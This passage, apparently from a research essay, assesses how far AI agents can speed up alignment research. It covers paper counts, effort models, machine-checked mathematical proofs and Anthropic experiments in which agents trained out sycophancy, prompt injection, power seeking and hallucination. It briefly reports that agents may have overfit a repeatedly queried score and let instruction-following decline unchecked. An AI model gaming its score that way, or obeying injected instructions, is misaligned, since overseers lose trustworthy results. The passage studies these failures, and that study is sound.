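### How much alignment research has been published

Estimates of the field's size depend heavily on what counts as safety research. An old estimate that about one AI paper in 100 is about safety comes from Hobbhahn and Räuker, who searched a preprint server for papers from 2021. They found 533 results for a set of safety keywords and 35,000 for general AI terms, or about 1.5%. Broader general terms gave 47,000 results, which lowers the share to 1.1%.

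*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* gives a newer count, based on papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers and labelled 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety. The share grew from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only the two conferences held by the time of the count. By this count, the old estimate is several times too low for current research.

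Other definitions give larger numbers. *AI safety*, by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counts 11,829 articles with American authors between 2019 and 2024. It puts these at 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles. But ETO's definition, given in *How we define AI safety tools*, covers any research focused on making AI systems do their intended jobs with few harmful side effects, so it includes much work on ordinary reliability. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, or 12%.

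The conference papers are also spread unevenly across topics. There are 657 on interpretability and 457 on alignment training, but 34 on scheming and deception, 27 on agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems), nine on AI control, and five on model organisms (models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them). Together, the last four topics account for about one paper in 740. The count leaves out preprints, reports and forum posts, where much of this work appears, so it understates how much has been written on these topics.

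Even so, alignment as a whole is not in the same position as Gleam or MoonBit. If we roughly assume that a conference paper contains 12,000 tokens, the 2,328 papers contain about 28 million, as many as the whole collection from which Qwen learned Gleam. Most of the literature is also on the public web, where developers can gather it for training. Based on the number of repositories, Racket might be a better comparison. Models did worse in Racket than in Python but still solved many problems.

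The literature is also very recent. Three-quarters of the conference papers appeared in 2025 or 2026, so a model whose training data ends in early 2025 would have missed most of them, except those already available as preprints. An agent can search for and read new papers, but the experiments with libraries suggest that a model doesn't always correctly use information it has just been shown.

### Notes, failed experiments and private methods

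Published papers leave out much of what a new researcher learns from colleagues, such as which experiments failed and why someone dropped an idea. These counts include neither this unpublished knowledge nor public code. Some alignment researchers have also withheld results on purpose. Hobbhahn and Räuker mention that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, stopped publishing its results by default because they might speed up capabilities research.

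Carlsmith considers training an AI to imitate a top alignment researcher so closely that people could trust its work where they can't check it. Whether this is possible depends partly on how much of the researcher's work exists to train on. Carlsmith thinks developers may find ways around a shortage of data, but says it could prove a more fundamental barrier. Releasing notes and failed experiments would ease the shortage.

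Public training data is also thin for capabilities research, because the leading companies keep many of their best training methods secret. A model trained only on public text would know little about those methods, but a company can train its models on its own code, experiment logs and internal discussions. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff try to have AI do as much of their work as possible and tell the company's training teams about the limits they run into.

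A company's alignment team can benefit from private records too, but academics and independent researchers have no such records to train on. Where more staff work on capabilities than on alignment, the records will also contain more capabilities work. The difference in usable data between the two fields could therefore be larger than it appears from published papers, though no outsider can measure it.

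### Which steps of a project are rare

The main objection to the argument from thin data is that most of the work in an alignment experiment isn't specific to alignment. Researchers write the experiments in Python, using the same libraries and training code as capabilities researchers. In Anthropic's project, the agents that trained models to be less deceptive were doing ordinary post-training, apart from the benchmarks they used.

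The table lists the steps in a typical project of this kind, which is to find out whether a model deceives its users and train it not to. The labels are judgments based on the kind of work each step involves, since nobody has counted examples of each step in a model's training data.

| Step | What it requires | In training data |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which kind of deception matters | Ideas about how future models could cause harm | Rare |
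| Define it precisely enough to test | Separating deception from error or role-play | Rare |
| Build a set of test questions | Writing and filtering data, but also judging whether the questions fit the definition | Mixed |
| Run the model and score its answers | Python and standard libraries | Common |
| Train the model on honest answers | Standard fine-tuning code | Common |
| Check that other abilities survive | Public benchmarks | Common |
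| Analyse and plot the results | Ordinary statistics | Common |
| Work out why the score improved | Telling honesty apart from recognising the test | Rare |
| Judge what follows for more capable models | Combining evidence about systems that don't exist yet | Rare |

Africa divides alignment work along similar lines. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. Africa expected a gain of about twofold in turning a vague concern into a precise question, with no great change within 18 months, but admitted there was little quantitative evidence.

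The rare steps matter more the longer they take. Suppose they take 10 days of a 50-day alignment project, and AI makes them twice as fast and everything else ten times as fast. The project then takes 5 + 4 = 9 days, a speedup of 5.6. A 50-day capabilities project with only 5 days of rare steps would take 2.5 + 4.5 = 7 days, a speedup of 7.1. If the rare steps took half of the alignment project, its speedup would drop to 3.3. The day counts are invented, but they show that thin data could reduce the speedup only a little for projects that are mostly engineering and much more for conceptual research.

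It's hard to say how much of the difficulty with the rare steps comes from a lack of data, because other obstacles often accompany it. Africa lists the amount of training data as one of five properties that determine how quickly AI can automate a task, and notes that these properties tend to occur together. Others include how easily people can check the result and how quickly they get feedback. The agents that mastered Brainfuck had little data, but they could run a program and find out within seconds if it was wrong. An agent that proposes a definition of deception has no such test, and more papers about deception wouldn't provide one.

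## Whether new work resists AI, or only work that is hard to check

Running tests helped agents make up for having little data on Brainfuck, and it might also help with work that no one has done before. If AI can find new ideas whenever a test exists, alignment research will fall behind only where it lacks tests. If AI is bad at finding new ideas even with a good test, better tests will help alignment researchers less.

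In Liang's model of human effort, novelty is the main obstacle. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives more weight to the difficulty of checking work, but thinks a lack of ideas can also limit AI.

### Liang's model of human effort

Liang divides a task into E decisions. For a share v of them, the AI can't reliably predict what the person wants, so the person has to explain it. The person also has to check the AI's output, correct its mistakes and divide the work into pieces it can handle. If c is the average cost of all this per decision, total human effort is

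H = (v + c)E

In the model, a task twice as large takes twice as much effort. A better AI lowers c, but effort still grows in proportion to the task's size unless v and c both fall to zero, in which case the person only has to state the goal. The model has no intermediate case. Liang considers this its sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong.

Liang simulated tasks of up to 5,000 decisions. Explaining a novel decision took one unit of effort, checking any decision took 0.05, and correcting a mistake took 2. A basic AI got 95% of routine decisions right and 30% of novel ones. A more capable AI got 99% and 70% right, caught 80% of its own mistakes and needed less checking. The table shows the human effort per decision.

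| AI and novel share | Explaining | Checking | Correcting | Total in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, v = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.377 |
| Basic, v = 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.841 |
| Basic, v = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 1.990 |
| More capable, v = 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.360 |

The middle columns are calculated from Liang's settings. For example, at v = 0.3 the basic AI gets 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 5% = 24.5% of decisions wrong, and correcting them adds 2 × 0.245 = 0.49 per decision. The totals therefore confirm the arithmetic but are not evidence about real work.

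Liang assumes that each decision takes one unit of effort without AI. With the basic AI, the average effort per decision is 0.15 + 2.3v, where v is the share of decisions that are novel. The AI therefore saves effort only if v is below about 37%. At v = 0.8, people would spend about twice as much effort as they would without AI. Liang uses this result to explain the slowdown in METR's early-2025 trial.

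With the more capable AI, most of the remaining effort goes into explaining, because Liang held v at 0.3. However, a more capable AI might also guess more of what people want.

### Assumptions that could fail

The model treats decisions as independent, but in a real project one high-level choice can settle many smaller ones. Liang thinks this could save a lot of effort, though effort would still grow almost as fast as the task. The model also treats every decision as either novel or routine. If the AI instead guessed decisions correctly 70% of the time, the person would still have to step in for some of them, so effort would grow with the task.

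Liang also assumes that people know what they want from the start, but in exploratory work they often find out along the way, which takes more effort. Another assumption is that people must inspect the AI's output to check it, but a test suite or proof checker can remove most of that effort.

Finally, the model assumes that the AI doesn't learn during a task. Suppose the chance of a decision being novel fell to 1/2 for the second decision, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The person would then have to explain about 7 decisions in a task of 1,000, and only about 14 in a task of a million. Liang thinks such learning is the most likely way for the model to fail, but wrote in March 2026 that no current system could do it. The Brainfuck agents came fairly close, since they kept useful code from one problem to the next.

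A task can also be new to the world without being novel in Liang's sense. "Prove the Riemann hypothesis" specifies exactly what the person wants, even though nobody knows how to do it. Liang allows that human effort need not grow with the task when the goal is fully specified and a machine can check the result.

But Liang also classifies frontier research as almost entirely novel and argues that new insights must come one after another, so running more agents wouldn't produce them faster. The paper concludes that AI will be very good at exploiting existing knowledge but "mediocre at pushing the frontier". This prediction is about work that is new to the world, and results from later in 2026 can test it.

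### Greenblatt's account of checkable software

Greenblatt gave the other explanation in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. It uses METR's "time horizon", the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

Greenblatt estimated that the time horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on METR's task set. Greenblatt had expected a factor of about four, and now thought that more than 100 was plausible. By this estimate, public models in March 2026 would succeed half the time on such tasks at a length that would take a person somewhere between a month and several years. They would succeed 90% of the time only on much shorter tasks.

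Greenblatt's explanation is that agents can write their own tests. An agent first builds a set of tests or a benchmark, then changes the program, runs the tests, fixes what fails and repeats this until its budget runs out. A bad decision rarely ruins the project, because a later test usually exposes it. Several agents can also write tests separately, so one agent's misunderstanding is less likely to affect the whole project.

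Suppose, for example, that an agent makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps, which gives it a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. If tests catch 95% of these mistakes and the agent fixes them, only 0.05% of steps go fatally wrong. The agent then has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 1,386 steps, so its time horizon is 20 times longer. This assumes that every step is equally risky, but Greenblatt notes that, in practice, an AI's success varies mostly because some tasks are harder for it than others.

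When results are easy to check, AI companies can use the checks to train a model, and the model can use them while it works. Greenblatt thinks AI does much worse on tasks where the company can check the result but the model can't. When the company can't easily check it either, performance drops further, but seemingly by less.

### Ideas and taste as separate limits

Greenblatt doesn't think good tests are enough. The more a project depends on a clever idea, the less an agent can achieve by making small improvements. For instance, a test can show that a program is too slow without suggesting a faster algorithm.

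Greenblatt treats taste as another limit. AI often made poor choices where the right one wasn't obvious, and its taste was improving much more slowly than its general ability to work as an agent. Greenblatt suspects that taste in one field doesn't transfer well to others, so it improves mainly through pre-training or training in the field itself.

Greenblatt's own trials give some support to these distinctions. On two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task that was hard but easy to check, they made only as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They were bad at finding ideas and choosing between them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Greenblatt saw the same poor judgment when trying to automate safety projects.

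These were only a few tasks, and people had already heavily optimised the subject of the research task. But difficulty in checking results can't explain why the agents did so much worse on the research task.

According to Redwood Research, most AI research at companies doesn't fit the favourable description either, because it usually needs expensive experiments, or taste in choosing and interpreting them. The clearest exceptions are well-specified software tools, faster code for experiments, and some work on prompts and agent scaffolding.

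In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ryan Greenblatt*, 2026), Greenblatt nevertheless called AI research "pretty verifiable". Researchers can see when they are halfway to a goal, and improvements usually add up. Companies can also train a model on many small research tasks, such as making a tiny language model learn faster. Greenblatt expects the skill a model gains from these tasks to transfer fairly well to full-sized research. On this view, capabilities researchers have an advantage even though their largest experiments are expensive, because they can train AI on small ones.

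### A search for simple explanations

Another researcher tested several explanations on METR's tasks and found little support for any of them. The researcher used GPT-5.4 to inspect each task and score it on about 25 factors, nearly all of them yes-or-no. These included whether an agent could easily check its own score, whether the task resembled common training material, and whether it needed new ideas.

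The researcher then compared four models' actual success rates with the rates implied by their time horizons. If a model's horizon implied a 60% chance of success on a task but the model succeeded 80% of the time, the task was easier for AI than its length suggested.

The three factors the researcher had named in advance as most promising had small effects, and one effect was opposite to the expected direction. Among the other factors, the only notable result was that AI seemed to do better on tasks it could solve by combining known approaches, but this was barely significant, and on only one of three measures.

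The confidence intervals were wide, so the result doesn't rule out Greenblatt's explanation. METR's tasks are also fairly similar to one another. Nearly all are software tasks that a program can grade, so they don't show how AI does on work that nobody can easily check. But the agents could check their own progress on some of these tasks and not on others. Greenblatt expects that difference to matter most, so the study should have had some chance of detecting its effect.

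The researcher still thinks AI is much better at some tasks than at others of the same length, and suspects that familiar methods and steady feedback both contribute to the difference.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Open problems in mathematics offer a cleaner test because their solutions are new by definition and a proof checker can confirm them. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, have a real part of one-half. The zeta function is a formula closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

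On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Alpöge describes giving Claude substantial guidance in the announcement, which is quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Alpöge had Claude work on how to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, and found the right place to apply them to the real problem. After that, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The announcement's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a result, to 16 November.

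Claude contributed important ideas as well as technical work. At one point the proof repeats a construction in a chain, and Claude suggested using about √X repetitions for a sum over X numbers. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

Earlier in the year, Claude had made progress on a related question with much less help, increasing the proportion of zeros that mathematicians could prove obey the hypothesis. Scientific American reported that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 other copies of itself to vet its approaches, while the people involved did little more than encourage it. According to Anthropic, the result was an unintended by-product of asking Claude to resolve the hypothesis itself. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way for those approaches to settle the full problem.

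Claude therefore got a partial result nearly alone and a full proof with an expert choosing the direction. Alpöge's guidance may explain the difference, but by October Claude could also build on new results, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the guidance helped.

The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it met four criteria:

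- Experts had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two programs confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly that statement.
- Several independent checkers accepted the proof.

Only the first criterion required mathematical judgment, and experts had done that work before the proof appeared. The checks took about a day.

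Mathematicians will need much longer to understand the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a 265-page guide that puts part of the argument into ordinary mathematical language but still relies on 13 intermediate claims it doesn't prove outright. Those gaps in the guide don't make the theorem less certain. In alignment, though, people may need to understand why a method works before they can tell whether it will work on a different system.

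AI companies are less likely to have publicised the Riemann hypothesis just because it happened to suit AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, says people had named it in advance as a warning sign more often than any other challenge. According to Mowshowitz, just before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus still did not expect a solution until around 2035.

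Yudkowsky thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including making better AI. If he is right, the proof suggests that alignment research would fall behind capabilities research, because capabilities researchers can test more of their work.

### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

Four days later, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many edges one may have to follow to get between two corners of a polytope, a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions. Hirsch suggested in 1957 that this is never more than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. For a cube, that limit is 6 − 3 = 3, and getting between opposite corners does take three edges.

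Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Santos disproved this in 2010 with a shape whose longest route was about 5% too long. Researchers then asked whether some polynomial in the two numbers, such as a square or a cube, always gives a large enough limit. OpenAI proved that no polynomial does. The result has little practical use because the smallest shape in the proof seems to have 10^(10^19) dimensions.

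People had tried hard to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and experts hadn't agreed on whether it was true. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls leading an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it. OpenAI's release also settled the problem from a second collaboration that Kalai ran five years later.

OpenAI didn't disclose how much people guided this work, what instructions they gave the model or how much computing power it used, Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*. For an earlier release in October, OpenAI said that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. That suggests the Hirsch result might not have needed much guidance either,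 but doesn't establish it.

Huiberts, who researches this kind of optimisation, hadn't read the 57-page proof but believed the result because it had a Lean certificate. Checking the result therefore took an expert almost no effort.

### The attack on HAWK

A result in cryptography shows that AI can also find new ideas when checking them is less mechanical. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving the strength of a 128-bit scheme would reduce the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64.

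The model worked with one researcher and needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. It therefore had more guidance than a single prompt would give and less than a research team would, though these figures don't show who had the main idea. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Two years of review had not found the weakness, but experts acted on it within a day of seeing it.

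### New work without a checker

These three results refute the claim that work is impossible for AI just because it is new to the world. They also count against Liang's prediction that AI would be mediocre at the frontier, at least where people have stated a precise goal. They don't refute the formula H = (v + c)E, since a precise goal makes v small and a proof checker makes c small.

But a checker doesn't guarantee success. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems for the October release and published results on 372. The company says the model fully solved 63% of those, or about 6% of the problems it attempted. The unsolved problems may have needed ideas the model didn't have, as Greenblatt's account would suggest, or just more computing time. The average result used roughly as much computing power as three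 hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro session.

Only 42% of the 372 results in the October release came with a complete, machine-checked Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others "could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results in computer science and related fields. Within four days, the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

That is a low rate of known errors, but few people could have read hundreds of difficult papers in four days. Leech and colleagues add that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A proof checker can't confirm that match, so even in mathematics someone has to judge whether the AI proved the right statement.

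Work on new theories is harder to check than work on stated problems. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, Patel objected that AI had produced many specific results in mathematics but nothing like the invention of group theory, the general study of symmetry. Greenblatt replied that AI was already finding small new ways of thinking about problems and that he expected it to gradually progress to larger ones.

The interview took place before the Riemann proof, which contains new ideas that mathematicians are still trying to extract. But Claude developed those ideas to reach a goal that Riemann set in 1859. A mathematician who invents a theory has no such goal, and colleagues may need years to find out whether the theory is useful.

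Conceptual alignment research is more like inventing a theory. Recent results suggest that if researchers could write down a theorem guaranteeing that a system is safe, AI might well help prove it. But researchers would still have to decide whether the theorem captured what they meant by "safe". None of the 2026 results tests how well AI makes that kind of decision, because mathematicians and cryptographers had already agreed on what would count as success.

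### Twelve models and one experiment

AI may also be improving unnoticed at work that seems impossible to check. One researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. The paper proposed having AI systems debate each other so that a person could judge claims too hard to check directly.

In the experiment, a judge sees only six pixels of a handwritten digit. One debater argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they take turns revealing pixels. To reproduce the experiment, a model had to write code to train the judge and to let the debaters plan their moves. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and gave each model three attempts.

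The number of requirements met rose steadily from GPT-3.5 onwards. A simple pass-or-fail score would make the ability seem to appear suddenly, because almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed. GPT-3.5 could define the image classifier but not much else. o1 was the first model to build a real planning system for the debaters, in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close but made subtle errors, such as omitting a minus sign, which made the lying debater help its opponent. Most attempts by GPT-5 and later models worked, including all three by GPT-5.6.

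Steady improvement can look sudden, for example if a model meets each requirement with the same probability, independently of the others, and succeeds only if it meets all 14.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Requirements met on average | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.006% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
| 99% | 13.9 | 87% |

These probabilities are invented, but the pattern would be similar for any task that needs many things to go right at once. Researchers who reject every experiment an AI proposes might therefore not notice that the proposals get closer to being good with each new model.

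The researcher also argues that the task would have looked impossible to check in 2023, because the attempts were so bad that a test could hardly have distinguished the better ones from the worse ones. Once models began producing partly working code, the same 14 requirements separated them easily.

This was a single task with only three attempts per model. The experiment was also years old, so the models may have learned about it in training. The researcher could write the list because the right answer was already known. Nobody can write such a list for an undiscovered alignment idea, although researchers could list some properties that any good idea should have.

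### Whether a task stays uncheckable

People can sometimes make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Jason Wei makes this point in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which proposes that AI is easier to train on tasks whose results are easier to verify. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and a good set of tests saves people from reading every line of a program. Once somebody has written the key or the tests, people can use them to check any number of attempts.

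Mathematicians made the Riemann hypothesis checkable in this way. They spent years building Lean's library and stating the hypothesis in Lean, so others could confirm a 17-million-line proof in about a day.

Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for training. The table labels two tasks discussed above, and one that alignment researchers face, on each property, based on judgment rather than measurement.

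| Property | Making a program faster | Proving a stated theorem in Lean | Judging whether a safety test predicts how a model will behave |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what counts as a good solution | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Checking takes seconds | Usually | Sometimes | No |
| People can check many solutions at once | Yes | Yes | Only with many experts |
| The check closely tracks quality | Mostly | Yes, if the statement is right | Unknown |
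| The check shows how good a solution is | Yes | No, only whether it is correct | Hardly |

Preparation could improve some entries in the last column. If researchers recorded how well past safety tests predicted the behaviour of deployed models, they could use those records as a rough answer key for scoring an AI's judgments about similar tests. The key's usefulness would depend on future models behaving enough like past ones.

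Some obstacles are harder to remove. Wei's example is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which takes years to test. Alignment researchers may face similar delays when they study how a model's behaviour changes over long use. Griffin argues that the most direct tests of a very capable system would be too dangerous to run. Preparation also doesn't help much when experts disagree about what counts as a good answer, because whoever writes the answer key has to take a side.

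## What happened when AI agents were given alignment research to do

Anthropic researchers have twice chosen an alignment problem, built a way to score solutions, and left AI agents to look for methods that raised the score. The agents outscored human researchers both times, although they had advantages that the humans lacked. There is less evidence about safety projects that haven't been set up this way, though Greenblatt has tried to automate some small ones.

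### Learning from a weaker teacher

The first experiment was on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one, just as people may one day have to train models more capable than themselves. Leike thinks this is one of the areas where people can measure progress.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. In the main task, a model picks the better of two chatbot replies. The teacher labelled a set of examples, making many mistakes, and the student had to learn from those labels without seeing the correct ones.

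The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when researchers train it on correct labels. A student that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and a student that copies its teacher exactly, mistakes included, scores 0. To score above 0, a method has to help the student work out which labels are wrong or make use of what the student already knows.

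Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, for a total of 800 hours, and reached 0.97. Computing power and model use cost about $18,000.

Each agent could train models on its own machine, send predictions to a server that returned a score, and share results and code with the other agents. The researchers didn't tell them what steps to follow. A training run took less than two hours, so an agent could soon find out whether an idea worked.

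Some of the successful methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, and then on all of them at a lower learning rate. This gave a PGR of 0.68, about three times the researchers' best. A more elaborate method reached 0.93. It searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that seemed to separate right answers from wrong ones, and gave more weight to labels that matched the pattern. It then adjusted the student to give the same verdict when the two replies were swapped.

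Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' methods, and spent far less time checking them than they would have needed to invent them.

### How far ahead the agents were

If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, those hours would have cost about $16,800, nearly as much as the agents cost. The agents' main advantage was that many copies could work day and night.

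The researchers were also tuning existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. Nobody measured how long people would have needed to reach 0.97, so we can't calculate how much the agents sped up the research.

The 0.97 figure may also be slightly too high. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and keep whatever scored best, so some of their improvement may have been specific to that test. The methods' results on other tasks are better evidence.

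In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers tried two of the best methods from the chat task on judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems, adjusting the settings but not the methods themselves. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, and the programming score was still twice that of the best method the researchers had tuned. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at programming. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

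The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report describes it as one of the top-performing methods and gives it a PGR of 0.78 on the original task. The trial therefore doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would do on a large model.

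Wen and colleagues suspect the method didn't work because they had Sonnet 4 answer with only a single letter, which didn't draw out its own opinions well enough. They also think the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given. If so, alignment researchers who let agents experiment on small models will need to repeat much of the work on large ones, and will lose some of the advantage of needing less computing power.

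### Many attempts in place of good taste

The researchers gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of each example. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. They still reached almost three times the researchers' PGR, but they improved more slowly than the agents with starting points and finished with a lower PGR.

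More detailed guidance made the agents' results worse. When the researchers prescribed a sequence of planning, coding and testing, the agents rushed into full experiments without first running a small test of the main assumption. They also did much worse when Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance. Many of those ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and an agent without the list would have dropped them after the first bad results.

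The agents therefore seem to have been better at finding out which ideas worked than at predicting which would. This supports Leike's argument that fast experiments can make up for weak research taste. Wen and colleagues go further and suggest that a variety of ideas may matter more than taste, if taste just means picking directions that turn out well. But trying many ideas works only if each test requires few resources and gives an informative result. Anthropic chose this problem partly because it has a single objective measure of success, and acknowledges that most alignment problems lack one.

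The experiment could still help with fuzzier problems. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked in many fields, developers could use it to train a model to judge research that humans can't judge reliably. The poor result on programming and the failed trial on Sonnet 4 suggest that nobody has such a method yet.

### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues gave agents a broader set of problems. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small open models (two to seven billion parameters). For each kind, the researchers chose three to five benchmarks on which the agents had to improve the models' scores, and kept another hidden to test whether the improvement carried over. The table shows five of the ten, with Anthropic's descriptions of the hidden tests.

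| Failure | What the model does wrong | What was different about the hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | A new dataset in which the user keeps pushing back |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | The model works as an agent with tools |
| Power seeking | Does harm or acquires things secretly for needless advantage | New games from the same benchmark |
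| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | A new dataset about checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Questions about science |

Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. For each method, an agent wrote a short paper explaining the idea, and an AI monitor checked the code for rule violations. The agent could then train the model for about half an hour on one chip. It was not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use any benchmark data.

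The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the training closes. Chen and colleagues combined the results from several benchmarks using the geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 40%, while an ordinary average would give 57%. If a method closes none of the gap on one benchmark, its combined score is zero.

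For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then repeated the training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement persisted. They also used a tool called Petri to run automated audits like those Leike cites. The trained models behaved better than the originals in almost all the audits.

In separate runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap, so better behaviour does not mean that the agents had solved the problem.

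### The narrower title and the cost in other abilities

Anthropic announced the study under a title that said automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The paper's current title drops that word and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning ones researchers already know how to measure. The limit matters because people had already done much of the hard work by deciding which failures mattered, finding benchmarks for them, and checking examples by hand to see whether each benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

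The number of benchmarks also mattered. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods didn't carry over to the hidden one. So a researcher who wants to use agents on a newly discovered failure may first have to build several different tests for it.

The training may also have made the models worse at other things. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but according to Anthropic's longer account, this check missed drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but if the training had no effect, all ten scores would fall only about one time in a thousand. That estimate is rough because the tests used the same questions each time, so the ten results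 aren't independent.

An alignment method that makes a model noticeably worse at following instructions may be unusable in a product until someone improves it. The agents' score gave them no reason to make that improvement as long as the method passed the check.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the ten failures. The participants had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the research team implemented each idea and tested it on the same benchmarks.

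On all seven, the agents found a method that scored higher than the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. On three of them, no human idea both improved every benchmark and passed the check on other abilities. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

The people had no chance to see their results and try again, as the agents did constantly, so a human idea that failed because of one badly chosen setting stayed a failure. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison of ability. A fairer test would compare the human ideas with the first method each agent tried, or give people the same scoring system and several days to use it.

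The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 methods, and the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how well the method works. Suppose, with invented figures, that every method really closes 20% of the gap and that random noise typically moves a score by 3 points. The best of 150 scores would then average about 28%. The 30 human ideas covered seven failures, or about four ideas each, and the best of four scores would average about 23%. The agents would therefore appear to win by 5 points even if their methods were no better. Noise can't explain the whole result, since the agents' methods also beat the untrained models on the hidden benchmarks, but it makes the size of the lead unreliable.

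The study is better evidence for a division of labour, which is how Chen and colleagues interpret it. People build the benchmarks, agents try far more methods than people could, and people refine the most promising ones. If alignment teams worked this way, their uplift would depend on how long people take to build the benchmarks and refine the methods.

### Human directions and new ideas

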